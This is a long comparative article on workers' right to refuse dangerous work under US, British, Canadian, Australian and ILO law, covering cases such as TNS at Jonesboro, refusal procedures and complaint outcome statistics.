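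The International Labour Organisation (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, uses nearly the same pair of words. Article 13 of its *Convention concerning Occupational Safety and Health* (1981), usually called Convention 155, covers workers who leave "an imminent and serious danger" to their own life or health. Governments that ratify the treaty must protect these workers from "undue consequences" in line with national practice, which gives governments considerable discretion. Some American laws are also explicit about time. According to OSHA, railway and public transit workers must reasonably believe that they face an "imminent danger of death or serious injury" and that there is too little time to remove it.

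In Canada's federally regulated industries, such as banking and air travel, employees can refuse work over a threat that is either imminent or serious. Since October 2014, the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985) has defined "danger" as something that could reasonably be expected to pose "an imminent or serious threat" to the life or health of anyone exposed to it, before the employer can correct it. The Government of Canada's *Definition of "Danger"* (2014), guidance issued that month, describes an imminent threat as one "on the point of happening" and a serious threat as a substantial one, so a serious threat need not be about to happen.

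An earlier version of the *Canada Labour Code* defined danger more broadly, covering any "existing or potential hazard" and any "current or future activity" that could reasonably be expected to cause injury or illness. It specifically named disease and damage to the reproductive system, which often appear long after exposure. *OHS Month Part 2*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, called the new definition narrower. In *Changes to federal right to refuse provisions cause for concern and confusion*, the Workers Health & Safety Centre complained that a change meant to bring clarity had instead raised "significant questions and concerns".

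The government's guidance restores some of what the new definition left out. It counts a "potential substantial threat" as serious, includes illness, and says nobody has to establish exactly when the threat will materialise. Expert opinion, an experienced worker's opinion or a reasonable inference from known facts can support the claim, but "speculation or hypothesis" cannot. However, the guidance is only the government's reading of the statute, which no longer names disease. The Code also rules out refusals over a danger that is "a normal condition of employment", so a roofer can't refuse a job just because it is high up.

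Australia's wording deals with delayed harm most neatly. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), a template for state and territory laws, lets a worker stop work over a "serious risk" to health or safety that comes from "an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". The exposure has to be near, but the illness can come decades later. Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum Model WHS Act* (2022) gives the coverage of these long-latency diseases as an advantage of the wording. Unions Tasmania's *The Right to Cease or Refuse Unsafe Work* includes asbestos among its example hazards, alongside live wires and falls from height.

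The worker also does not have to show that the risk exists. The memorandum requires a "reasonable concern", one that is not "fanciful, illogical or irrational" and that gives a rational basis for stopping. The wording is less clear about harm that accumulates. One morning in a cloud of asbestos may be a serious risk by itself. But if a dust is harmful only after thousands of shifts, an employer could argue that no single shift adds a serious risk, and could make the same argument about every shift.

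### Depleted uranium at Jonesboro

The National Labor Relations Board faced the problem of accumulating harm in a dispute that lasted 21 years. TNS made armour-piercing ammunition from depleted uranium at a plant in Jonesboro, Tennessee. The process released a mildly radioactive dust that could cause cancer and kidney damage in people who breathed it for long enough. State inspectors visited eight times between September 1979 and the end of April 1981, and found failings every time. In January 1981, after the inspectors found too much uranium in the air, the company made respirators compulsory in parts of the plant until it could install better equipment in August.

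The union represented about 100 workers. In March 1981 it told TNS that they would stop work when their contract ended and stay out until the company had corrected the safety violations. They walked out on 1 May. Their contract had ended by then, so the walkout did not breach it and the company could not lawfully fire them for it. But American employers may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, and TNS began hiring replacements that summer. When the workers offered to return in February 1982, TNS refused to take them back. They needed section 502 to apply because the stoppage would then not count as a strike and, in the Board's view, the company would have to give them their jobs back.

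The Board ruled against them in 1992, but its members could not agree on a test. Two of them would have required either a marked change for the worse that created a "substantial threat of imminent danger", or so much past exposure that any more would be an unacceptable risk. A federal appeals court sent the case back and asked for a rule that a majority supported. In the NLRB's *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999), the majority rejected the earlier test as too heavy a burden on workers and set four requirements for "cumulative, slow-acting dangers":

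1. The workers believed in good faith that their conditions were abnormally dangerous.
2. This belief was a contributing cause of the stoppage.
3. Ascertainable, objective evidence supported the belief.
4. The danger they perceived posed an immediate threat of harm.

Even a claim about cancer could meet the fourth requirement, because the Board required the danger to be immediate but not the illness. A worker needed to show only "a presently existing, reasonable possibility of serious incipient or future illness or injury". The Board reasoned that with cumulative exposure there will probably never be one moment when leaving is obviously necessary, and that some workers may learn from their illnesses that they stayed "far too long".

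Member Hurtgen dissented over the second requirement. He would have protected the workers only if they would have stayed at work had there been no danger. Otherwise, he argued, even a minor safety grievance could protect a strike that was really about money. The majority replied that, under his test, workers with both grievances would have to give up their right to strike over pay to escape a danger. The majority's reply seems right for a plant like this one, where a slow danger will nearly always overlap with some round of bargaining.

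The company appealed. In *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2002), the Sixth Circuit accepted all four requirements and said the Board had defined the fourth so loosely that it was "not difficult to fulfill". The court also accepted that the workers honestly feared the dust and had walked out partly because of it. But it refused to enforce the Board's order because it thought the objective evidence was too weak.

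The Board had relied on four facts: airborne dust had exceeded the permitted concentration at 11 work stations, many workers had worn respirators for long periods, radiation doses were high for the industry, and so were levels of uranium in urine. The court saw the respirators as a response to the danger, not as part of it. Whole-body doses ranged from 1.06 to 2.16 rems (a unit of radiation dose) between 1975 and 1980, against a legal limit of 5 a year, which regulators had set with a wide margin for safety. The state could have closed the plant but did not, and at its last inspection before the walkout, in March 1981, it had found that many things needed improvement but that there was no crisis.

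The court's treatment of the urine tests is less convincing. It said the results were within the US Army standard that the state used, but it also reported that 52% of employees had given at least one sample above the level at which that standard called for notice, and 19.5% at least one above the level at which it called for action. It did not explain how both statements could be true. A guideline from the federal nuclear regulator set an action level less than a third as high.

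The court also objected to the delay. The union had filed its complaint in 1982, back pay had been building up ever since, and the company's business had changed. So the court threw out the order instead of returning the case to the Board.

Workers who face a slow danger don't have to wait until they are ill to refuse work, but the outcome of the case offers them very little encouragement. They need measurements, and readings within official limits count heavily against them, as does a regulator's decision to leave the plant open when it knows about the problem. The court allowed workers to answer this by showing that the regulator missed or misunderstood egregious evidence, was moving too slowly, or did not fully know or control the situation. Where no regulator has set a limit, an employer cannot point to one, but the workers also lack the most obvious standard for judging the danger.

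Even the test is less secure than it was in 2002. The Sixth Circuit said that courts had to accept the Board's reading of section 502 because it was reasonable, without saying that it was the best one. The U.S. Supreme Court abolished that kind of deference in 2024, so a court that took up the question again would have to decide for itself what the section means.

### Danger to other people

The American safety regulation protects a worker who refuses "to expose himself" to a danger, but it does not mention danger to anybody else. This matters to people whose work mainly endangers others. Garrahan describes a machine operator who had many blind spots and asked for a second person to help him avoid hitting pedestrians and co-workers. His employer refused, and he left the site. OSHA dismissed his complaint, finding that he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Garrahan criticised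 the investigators for failing to establish whether he had quit or been sent home, but did not question their finding about his fear.

Truck drivers and seamen have wider protection under their own laws. As OSHA summarises them, a driver can refuse to operate a commercial vehicle over a reasonable fear of serious injury "to himself or to the public" because of its condition. A seaman can refuse because of a danger to himself, other seamen or the public. Neither summary requires the danger to be imminent, but both require the worker to have asked the employer to correct it, without success. Including the public makes sense because a truck with bad brakes may well hurt someone other than its driver.

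In Britain, section 100(1)(e) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons", and does not limit those persons to colleagues. Section 44 uses the same words to protect employees from punishments short of dismissal. The *Canada Labour Code* covers danger to the employee or "another employee" from a machine or an activity, but a dangerous place counts only if it endangers the person refusing. British Columbia's provincial rule is broader, letting a worker refuse over an "undue hazard" to "any person", according to Mondaq's *Right to refuse unsafe work federal developments*. Australia's model law covers only the worker's own health or safety, but Safe Work Australia's text lets a trained health and safety representative direct workers in the representative's group to stop when those workers are at serious risk.

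The broadest American wording applies to contractors' employees at US Department of Energy sites, which include nuclear weapons plants and research laboratories. The current rule, the eCFR's *10 CFR part 708*, covers a reasonable fear of serious injury to the employee, "other employees, or members of the public". Under section 708.6, a reasonable person must conclude that taking part carries a "substantial risk" of a serious accident, an injury or damage to health or safety. The rule doesn't require the danger to be imminent or too urgent to wait for an inspector. The wording has hardly changed since the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Ch. III* (2012), and the rule dates from 1992.

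Section 708.6 also covers employees who lack the training or skills to do the task safely. The labourer in Garrahan's memorandum who had never learned to drive a forklift would have qualified without having to prove how dangerous driving it was. Separately, the rule protects employees who refuse to take part in something they believe would break a federal health or safety law.

In return, the energy rule protects the employee only if he first asked the employer to remove the danger and the employer declined. Within 30 days of refusing the work, he must also report the danger and his reasons to the employer, a higher contractor, the Department of Energy, Congress or another responsible official. The OSHA regulation requires a request to the employer only "where possible". The energy rule has no such exception, so on its literal wording it gives less protection to someone who has to leave before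 asking.

### Ten minutes, three days and twenty years

Suppose an employer assigns a worker to run a storage tank all week, starting on Monday. In the first case, the tank could burst within ten minutes. In the second, a crack is growing, and the tank could burst at any time from Thursday on. In the third, the tank is sound but gives off dust that may cause lung disease in people who breathe it for twenty years. In each case, the worker is the person in danger, honestly and reasonably believes the danger exists, has no safe alternative, and has unsuccessfully asked the employer to fix the problem. The answers below concern a refusal on Monday. Where an answer is uncertain, it is a reading of the wording, not settled law.

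| Law | Ten minutes | Three days | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety regulation | Yes | Only if official enforcement would come too late | Very unlikely |
| US rail and transit laws | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| US truck and seamen's laws | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| US Energy Department rule | Yes | Probably | Probably, if the risk is substantial |
| Section 502, on the NLRB's test | Yes, with objective evidence | Probably, with objective evidence | Yes, if measurements show abnormal exposure |
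| Britain's section 100(1)(d) and (e) | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Canada Labour Code | Yes | Yes, unless the employer can repair it first | Possibly |
| Australia's model law | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if the present exposure is itself a serious risk |
| ILO Convention 155 | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |

The transport laws apply only if the tank is part of a truck, a ship or a railway. In the three-day case, the worker's position also changes as the week goes on. A British employee who reports the crack on Monday and refuses to work on Thursday morning is protected for the complaint and has a strong claim for the refusal. An American worker should call OSHA on Monday, because if nothing has happened by Wednesday night, the call is good evidence that the regular channels were too slow.

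In the twenty-year case, the US regulation gives the worker almost no protection, since he has two decades to call an inspector. A sudden change in exposure may be different. Garrahan gives the example of a worker who handled waste high in lead and arrived one day to find his usual protective suit replaced with one he reasonably thought was inadequate. He asked for the old suit, refused to work without it and lost his job. OSHA staff dismissed his complaint because he had not gone through official channels, but Garrahan saw no sign that he had had time to. On that view, the test is how much time the worker has before the exposure begins, much as in the Australian law, though the memorandum does not say that the refusal met the other conditions.

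If the tank were at the edge of the site, where it could hurt only a family living next door, a worker who refused to work because of it would probably not be protected by the US safety regulation, section 502, the Canada Labour Code, the Australian model law or Convention 155, even if the tank could burst in ten minutes. A British employee could still rely on section 100(1)(e), and an Energy Department contractor's employee could rely on section 708.6.

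## How to refuse without losing protection

A worker who reasonably fears a serious danger can still lose protection by refusing in the wrong way. Some of the steps that preserve protection are among the US regulation's five conditions. Others are optional but leave evidence of what the worker feared and why. The Communications Workers of America fact sheet *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* tells members that they can show good faith by how they refuse.

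### Seven steps for an American worker

The union's advice and OSHA's public guidance together suggest roughly this order:

1. Name the hazard to the supervisor. A specific fault gives the employer something to check, and the complaint has its own legal protection even if the refusal turns out to have none.
2. Ask for a correction. The employer may fix the fault, or show that someone has already fixed it.
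3. Offer to do other, safe work. If another task was available, the worker had an alternative to refusing. The offer also makes it harder to argue that the worker just wanted to go home.
4. Call OSHA if there is time, and request an "imminent danger" inspection. The call shows that you tried official enforcement first.
5. Refuse only the dangerous part of the job, and say that you will do it once the employer has corrected the hazard. This ties the refusal to the danger.
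6. Stay on site until the employer orders you to leave. Otherwise the employer can say that you quit.
7. Keep a record, and speak in front of a union steward or colleague if you can. A complaint of retaliation has to reach OSHA within 30 days, so there is little time to reconstruct events.

A worker can complete the first three steps in a few sentences. The labourer in Garrahan's 2016 memorandum, who refused to drive a forklift and lost his job about ten minutes later, could have said that he had never learned to drive one, asked for a trained driver, and offered to do something else in the meantime. He had enough time for that, though perhaps not enough to reach anyone at OSHA.

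CWA suggests that members record whether the job was new or had recently changed, whether other workers had protested or refused, which chemicals were in use, and whether anyone had fallen ill. The union wants them to be able to prove that the job was "abnormally and objectively dangerous", which is close to the strict test for unions that have promised not to strike. A record that meets that test should be more than enough to show a reasonable belief.

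### What is different in Britain

British law requires fewer steps. Under section 100 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employee who leaves because of serious and imminent danger need not first call a regulator or ask for a correction. Asking is still wise, because the employee must not have been in a position to avert the danger, and speaking to the foreman might have averted it. The section also covers an employee who "proposed to leave", so an employer cannot avoid it by dismissing someone who has only announced a refusal.

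Whom to tell depends on how urgent the danger is. For an ordinary hazard, an employee whose workplace has a safety representative or committee should go through them where practicable. *Protection from detriment of employees warning of potentially harmful health and safety* (Anderson, 2023) discusses a case about the equivalent condition in section 44, which covers punishments short of dismissal. For serious and imminent danger, the Employment Appeal Tribunal has read extra words into section 100(1)(e) so that it also protects an employee who tells the employer about the danger "by any appropriate means".

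The clearest difference is that OSHA tells workers to stay on site until ordered off, whereas section 100(1)(d) expressly protects leaving the workplace "or any dangerous part" of it. But if gas fills one workshop and an employee goes straight home, the employer could argue that he left for some other reason. He can refuse to return only while the danger lasts, so he needs to keep in touch with the employer.

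Records matter in Britain too, partly because a tribunal has to judge an employee's protective steps by what he knew and the advice available to him. Francesco Accattatis worked for a London company that sold protective equipment. In April 2020, while off work with Covid symptoms, he told the company he was uncomfortable about travelling and coming in. He asked to work from home or be furloughed under a government scheme that would have given him 80% of his pay. The company refused and then dismissed him.

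The employment tribunal accepted that staying at home was an appropriate step, but held that asking for furlough or home working was not. In *Francesco Accattatis v Fortuna Group (London) Limited* (2024), Judge Auerbach of the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal had reached the second conclusion without applying the rule about knowledge and advice. Accattatis had told the company by email that the tax authority's helpline had confirmed that employees in self-isolation could be furloughed. So the advice was in evidence, though his representative does not seem to have relied on it at the original hearing.

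### The missing telephone call

Under Garrahan's test, workers need not have called OSHA if they had no time, although the agency's staff had held the lack of a call against three of the workers in the memorandum. A rule that always required the call would protect workers least in the most urgent cases. Under such a rule, the pipefitter whose lights failed would have had to keep welding in the dark until he reached OSHA.

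The regulation's test is whether official enforcement could remove the danger in time, while Garrahan's is whether the worker had time to contact OSHA. Suppose a worker can phone OSHA, but no inspector can come for two days and the danger is more immediate. Under the regulation's wording he can probably refuse at once, but under Garrahan's test his failure to call could count against him. The safest course is to call OSHA and refuse the task while waiting for an inspector.

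The pipefitter had no chance to call before he stopped welding, but his decision to leave the site is harder to assess. Once he had stopped and was safe, he could perhaps have asked for lamps or another task. The missing call was only one of OSHA's reasons for dismissing his complaint, and the memorandum does not settle the others.

The worker who received an unfamiliar protective suit seems to have done most things right, since he asked for the old suit before refusing. He could have strengthened his position by offering to work outside the contaminated area or by asking for the new suit's specifications. If the specifications had shown that the new suit kept out lead as well as the old one, his fear would have been much harder to defend.

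The machine operator who wanted a spotter to watch his blind spots had more time, probably enough to call OSHA, because he had known about the problem since an earlier job. On that job, the employer had turned down his request, saying that none of the other operators had a spotter. When his union hiring hall sent him there again, he refused to work without one and left.

The two sides also disagreed about how he came to leave. The operator said the employer had sent him home and stopped offering him work. The employer said he had quit, and that it had paid him for the whole day anyway. Garrahan told investigators to treat whether an employer dismissed a worker and whether the refusal was protected as separate questions. If a worker makes a protected refusal and leaves without saying he is quitting, OSHA should treat the employer's claim that he quit as a dismissal. That would not have protected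 the operator, because OSHA had found his fear unreasonable. But if he had waited for an order to leave, and had a witness to it, the two sides would have had less to dispute about his departure.

### When the refusal fails but a complaint survives

The five conditions do not apply to complaints, so a worker who refuses too early or too broadly may still have a good case if the employer was really punishing an earlier complaint. OSHA also protects workers who ask safety questions, report an injury or request a chemical's safety data sheet.

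Garrahan gives the example of a maintenance worker at a food factory whose managers wanted him to open a silo hatch while sugar was passing through, which stirred up dust. He had often complained about this. When he felt ill and refused, his employer suspended him. The next day a doctor diagnosed an illness caused by inhaling dust. He gave the diagnosis to his employer, which decided a day later to dismiss him. His refusal might not have been protected, because he had known about the dust long enough to have called OSHA. But the law could still protect his complaints and his report of the illness, which the investigators had barely considered.

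OSHA staff made a similar mistake with a worker who had headaches and nausea from a new chemical. The employer moved him to the night shift so nobody else would breathe the fumes. He said he passed out there several times and came round the next morning. The employer also told him not to wear protective equipment around other workers because it might startle them. When he called the manufacturer for safety information, the employer made him train his replacement. He refused and lost his job. OSHA dismissed the case as an "invalid work refusal", but Garrahan counted two refusals and many other protected acts, which would probably have needed a fuller investigation.

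### Ontario's staged procedure

Ontario, Canada, has a procedure that deals with most of these problems while the worker is still on site. According to the Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work*, a worker can refuse at first if he has "reason to believe" that a machine, the condition of the workplace or workplace violence is likely to endanger him. For machines and equipment, danger to another worker also counts. He must immediately tell the supervisor or employer why he is refusing, then stay in a safe place near his workstation. He doesn't have to mention the law or use special words, according to *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* (2026) by the Ontario Health Care Health and Safety Committee, a group of unions and employers that advises the province's labour minister. But the committee expects workers to report a hazard and give the supervisor a chance to fix it before they refuse.

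The employer must investigate straight away with the worker and a workers' representative present. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the worker needs "reasonable grounds" to believe that the danger continues in order to keep refusing. This wording is close to the standard for the initial refusal, and the main difference is probably what the worker now knows. By this stage he has heard the employer's explanation and seen any repairs, so he needs a reason to believe the danger remains despite them.

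The committee gives the example of a hospital cleaner whose eyes burn when she enters a small utility room. Her supervisor and the workers' representative go in with her and notice an odd smell. The representative's eyes sting, but the supervisor's don't. The supervisor guesses that someone has cleaned up a spill and asks her to go back to work. The cleaner's eyes are still watering, so she keeps refusing. A guess about a spill does not explain her symptoms, and the representative has them too. If the supervisor had found the source, removed it and aired the room, the cleaner would have needed a new reason to stay out.

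If the worker continues to refuse, someone must call a government inspector, who decides in writing whether the work is likely to endanger the worker or anyone else. If the inspector decides it is not, the worker normally returns to work. The first refusal can still be protected, because the worker needed only a reason to believe the work was dangerous. The inspector can also be wrong. KPMG's *OLRB clarifies rules around refusing unsafe work* (2024) describes three teachers who refused to be near a student who had seriously injured a support worker. An inspector found no basis for their refusal, but two of the three succeeded on appeal.

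While everyone waits for the inspector, the employer can give the refusing worker other reasonable work and ask someone else to do the refused job. The employer must tell the second worker about the refusal and the reasons, in front of a workers' representative. The second worker can refuse too. Under this rule, Whirlpool would have had to tell any replacements why Deemer and Cornwell refused to go onto the screen.

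Hospital staff and some other workers have a narrower right to refuse. They cannot refuse work because of a danger inherent in their job, or when refusing would directly endanger someone else. According to the Ontario Health Care Health and Safety Committee, an experienced laboratory technologist could not refuse to handle an infectious patient's blood sample in the ordinary course of work, but could refuse to test for a highly infectious virus without proper training and protection.

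### Pay during a refusal

Ontario's labour ministry considers a refusing worker to be at work while the employer investigates, and so entitled to normal pay. The ministry gives no similar view about the wait for an inspector. If the employer assigns other work during that wait, it presumably has to pay for it, but a worker with nothing to do is less certain to be paid. The employer cannot withhold pay as a punishment for refusing.

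Canada's federal rules are more generous. *Wages and benefits during work refusal*, from the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union, explains that workers are paid until work resumes or their shift ends. Workers due on the next shift are also paid, unless they had at least an hour's notice not to come in. Workers may have to repay the money if the labour board finds the stoppage unwarranted, but only if the employer proves that the workers knew there was no reasonable cause to fear danger, so those who made an honest mistake keep their pay.

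American workers have no such guarantee. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Whirlpool had to pay for the six lost hours, and CWA tells members not to expect pay unless their union contract provides for it. But if a power cut idled a whole crew and the employer paid everyone except a welder who refused to work in the dark, the welder would have a fairly strong claim of discrimination.

In Britain, section 44 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* forbids "any detriment" for a protected act. Stopping someone's pay can count as a detriment, according to the law blog Employment Law Worldview. An employee whose employer docks their wages for a protected refusal can therefore bring a claim while still employed.

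### How refusals fail

If a worker doesn't mention the danger at the time, a court will have little evidence of the belief except the worker's later explanation. There will be no record of a complaint or a request to have the hazard fixed, and there may be a message that gives some other reason for staying away. Rodgers's text to his manager, for instance, did not mention any danger at the workshop.

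A worker's conduct can also contradict a claim of fear. Mondaq's *Employee stopped production line to be difficult not due to safety issue* describes an Ontario worker who pressed the emergency stop button and said he had seen two colleagues fighting. He missed a meeting about it the next day, and his employer dismissed him. The labour board decided that this was not a proper refusal and that his poor workmanship had also been deliberate. His account would not have justified a refusal even if the board had believed it, because Ontario workers can refuse work over violence only when they are in danger themselves.

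Other refusals fail because the workers are really pressing a general grievance. In April 2000, Balfour Kilpatrick had 240 electricians at a pharmaceutical plant in Kent. The site was waterlogged and they could not dry their protective clothing properly. Two of them, acting as delegates, told management and asked for the afternoon off to dry out. The electricians were dissatisfied with the response, so they walked out together and did not work for two days, and the company dismissed them. Seventy-eight brought claims and won, but they lost on appeal, as the barrister Robert Spicer recounts. The delegates had already told the employer about the hazard, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that industrial action was not a "reasonable means" of doing so.

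In the United States, section 7 might well have protected the same walkout unless the workers were bound by a promise not to strike. But when a British employee asks for time off and then stays away for two days, it looks more like a protest than an escape from danger.

Refusing all work is a mistake when only one task is dangerous. Evidence of this mistake includes turning down a safe job or staying away after the employer has fixed the fault. The man who fell ill from the chemical had good reason to avoid the fumes, but refusing to train his replacement would have been much harder to justify if he could have done it in a clean room.

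## How refusals are judged afterwards and how often refusers win

Courts and agencies usually judge a refusal in three steps. They decide whether the law protected it, then whether it caused the punishment, then what remedy the employer owes. In the case of Oudahar, the London chef, the appeal tribunal sent the case back because the first tribunal had considered the employer's reasons for dismissing him without first deciding whether the law protected his refusal.

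### Getting a section 11(c) case to court

An American worker who relies on the safety regulation cannot sue the employer under it. The statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, gives the worker 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary investigates and finds a violation, the Secretary "shall bring an action" in federal district court. The judge can order "all appropriate relief", including reinstatement and back pay.

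Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a law firm's note for employers, describes how OSHA handles a retaliation complaint. An investigator first checks whether the complaint meets the minimum legal requirements. If it does, the employer sends a written account, the worker can answer it, and the investigator may interview witnesses. If the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, he or she passes the case to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue. Otherwise OSHA dismisses the complaint, and the worker can only ask the agency's whistleblower directorate to review the dismissal. Workers have tried and failed to force the Secretary of Labor to sue for them, according to Surma's *OSH Law Primer, Part VII*.

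The statute also gives the Secretary 90 days to tell the worker the result. OSHA's open retaliation investigations, under all the laws it enforces, were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before, according to its fiscal 2027 budget request. Those cases were still open, so they will have taken longer than that to finish.

### Whether the refusal caused the punishment

The cause is clear when a foreman fires someone on the spot for refusing, but it is harder to establish when the employer had another complaint about the worker. OSHA used to say that an employer broke section 11(c) if the protected act was a "substantial reason" for the punishment. OSHA's *Discrimination Against Employees Exercising Rights Under the Williams-Steiger Occupational Safety and Health* (2021) dropped that wording because the Supreme Court had read the word "because" more strictly in other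 employment laws. The Secretary must now show that the employer would not have punished the worker but for the protected act, though the act need not be the only reason or even the main one.

The trucking and rail laws take their test from an aviation statute. Under OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, the worker has to show only that the protected act was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against them. The employer can still win, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

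Suppose a worker on a final warning for lateness arrives late and makes a protected refusal the same morning, and her employer fires her. The evidence shows that the refusal played some part in the firing, but it is evenly balanced on whether she would have been fired for lateness alone. Under section 11(c) the Secretary loses, because the Secretary must prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't refused. Under the trucking or rail law the worker wins, because the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

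Under Britain's section 100, the protected act must be the main reason for the dismissal. If the main reason was lateness, but the employer would have overlooked it had the worker not refused, the worker would lose in Britain, while the Secretary would win in the United States. The American test, though strict, can therefore be easier to meet.

The "but for" test is hardest on workers who complained first and then made an unprotected refusal. The solid-waste labourer with the infected hands did roughly that. The Secretary would have had to show that the employer would have kept a labourer who refused the same work but had never complained. If a colleague had refused and received only a warning, that would have been good evidence. Under the transport laws, the employer would have to prove that it treated all refusers alike.

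Some workers face an easier test under state law. In 22 states and territories, a state agency enforces safety law for private employers instead of OSHA. OSHA told these agencies that they don't have to copy the "but for" test, as long as their own test is no harder on workers.

### A claim of the worker's own

OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, the trucking law, and OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* differ from section 11(c) at nearly every stage.

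| | Section 11(c) | Trucking and rail laws |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 30 days | 180 days |
| Link between protected act and punishment | No punishment but for the act | Act contributed, unless the employer clearly proves it would have acted anyway |
| Who can take the employer to court | Only the Labor Secretary | The worker too, if the Department has made no final decision after 210 days |
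| Relief | "All appropriate relief", including the job and back pay | The job, back pay with interest, damages, legal costs and up to $250,000 in punitive damages |

If OSHA finds that a truck driver's complaint probably has merit, it issues a preliminary order to reinstate the driver while the case continues, and the employer's objections do not suspend the order. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the driver can have a full hearing. According to OSHA's leaflet for rail workers, an administrative law judge hears the case and a review board can hear an appeal. In court, either side can ask for a jury.

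The trucking law is stricter when a driver refuses a trip because it would break a federal safety rule, rather than because the vehicle is dangerous. The trip must actually break the rule, and a reasonable belief that it would is not enough, according to OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA) Whistleblower Protection* (2019), which relies on an appeals court decision involving Koch Foods. A driver who refuses a trip because he honestly miscounted his permitted hours could therefore lose his job, while one who reasonably but wrongly thinks the steering is failing keeps his, provided he first asked the employer to fix it.

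British employees also bring their own claims, and no government official has to take up the case first. The tribunal decides whether the refusal was protected, why the employer dismissed the employee and what the remedy should be. Oudahar could appeal after losing at his first hearing, whereas an American whose section 11(c) complaint fails at OSHA gets no hearing.

### What happened to the complaints

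Few official figures separate refusals from other retaliation cases. The best are in Garrahan's 2016 memorandum. OSHA closed 165 complaints in the fiscal year ending September 2014, and 138 the next year, because it judged the refusals unprotected. These were 3.9% and 3.3% of the section 11(c) complaints it closed administratively, meaning without a full investigation.

Those percentages imply about 4,200 such closures a year. OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* shows 1,750 section 11(c) cases accepted for investigation in 2014 and 2,026 in 2015, so roughly three in ten complaints were accepted. The National Law Review cites a Bloomberg BNA study that found a higher share, 41%, for complaints filed from 2011 to 2013. The two figures may be based on different counting methods.

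The 165 and 138 leave out refusals that OSHA investigated and then dismissed, so they are not the total number of refusers who lost. They also leave out refusals that ended in a settlement or a win. Some of the refusals they do include may have been valid, since Garrahan found that staff had often recorded "invalid work refusals" without documents to show that they had considered the necessary facts. About 22% of the cases that two internal review bodies discussed in fiscal 2014 involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule, more than any other substantive issue. That is a large share for a type of complaint that made up about 4% of closures, but it is not OSHA's error rate on refusals, since review bodies presumably see the more doubtful cases.

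For section 11(c) as a whole, the latest year with published outcomes is fiscal 2023, when OSHA reached 2,688 determinations:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 12 | 0.4% |
| Settled | 675 | 25.1% |
| Dismissed | 1,550 | 57.7% |
| Withdrawn | 451 | 16.8% |

These figures cover everyone who said an employer had punished them for a protected act, including people who reported a hazard or an injury and never refused anything, so refusers may do better or worse. The 12 merit findings also understate how many workers had a good case, because an employer that expects to lose has a strong reason to settle first. The table counts a settlement as a positive outcome whether it returns the worker to the job with full back pay or pays only a few hundred dollars.

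Workers do no better at this stage under the transport laws, even though those laws set an easier test. From 2018 to 2023, about 27% of section 11(c) determinations ended in a merit finding or a settlement, against 24% under the trucking law and 14% under the rail law. These figures are only weak evidence that the test makes no difference. They don't include the federal court outcomes of the roughly 9% of rail cases that moved there before OSHA had finished, or the outcomes of dismissed cases in later hearings. An easier test may also encourage people to bring weaker claims.

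More recent figures cover only caseloads. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints under all its laws and accepted 3,352 for investigation. Many of the rest fell under other agencies' jurisdiction. State agencies completed 1,279 investigations of their own.

### Decided refusals in Canada

Harcourt and Harcourt (2000), in *When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected*, examined 272 decisions by Canadian arbitrators and labour boards about employees disciplined for refusing work they considered unsafe. They concluded that the decisions supported their hypothesis that boards treat the right to refuse as secondary to management's right to manage. Employees had to satisfy "many rigid conditions" to escape discipline. The researchers thought these conditions rested on the ideas that safety is properly management's responsibility and that efficient production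 depends on obedience.

The finding about rigid conditions is better supported than the explanation for it. A board that insists that workers report hazards to their supervisor may be deferring to management, but it may also think a supervisor cannot fix a fault nobody has mentioned. The study also predates Canada's current federal definition of danger by 14 years, so it is a poor guide to how boards decide now.

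Canadian refusers sometimes win. Erb Transport disciplined an employee, Terry McTaggart, before the investigations and appeals over his refusal were finished. The Canada Industrial Relations Board cancelled the discipline in *Terry McTaggart* (2005), finding that the company had disciplined him for using his right to refuse.

Estimates of how common refusals are often rest on guesswork. *Refusing unsafe work in Alberta* (2013), a post on a labour blog, had no statistics for the province and offered only an impression that refusals were rare and appeals even rarer.

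### Refusals that leave no record

These figures leave out refusals that employers accept, because nobody files a complaint about them. Those are the cases where the right works best. If the foreman at Marion had given Deemer and Cornwell another job, there would have been no reprimand or lawsuit, and their refusal would not have been counted. The same is true when a supervisor hears about a bad brake and sends the truck to the mechanics.

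Workers who were afraid and did the job anyway are missing too. They appear in the accident statistics if something went wrong, and otherwise only they know about it. Others lost their jobs and never complained, because they quickly found new work or didn't learn of the 30-day limit until it had passed.

A low success rate could therefore have two opposite explanations, and the official figures would look much the same under either. Employers might give way whenever the danger is obvious, so that mostly doubtful refusals end in a dispute. Or employers might punish justified and unjustified refusals alike, and most workers with good cases might give up.

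### Does a late judgment discourage justified refusals?

In principle, having someone else judge the refusal months later should not matter much, because the standard in the American regulation depends on "the circumstances then confronting the employee".

It is harder to predict how an official will apply the other conditions. If OSHA staff could misjudge the pipefitter's missing call with the regulation in front of them and while in no danger, a worker standing in the dark can hardly be expected to do better. Even a worker who is right about the danger still has a fair chance of losing.

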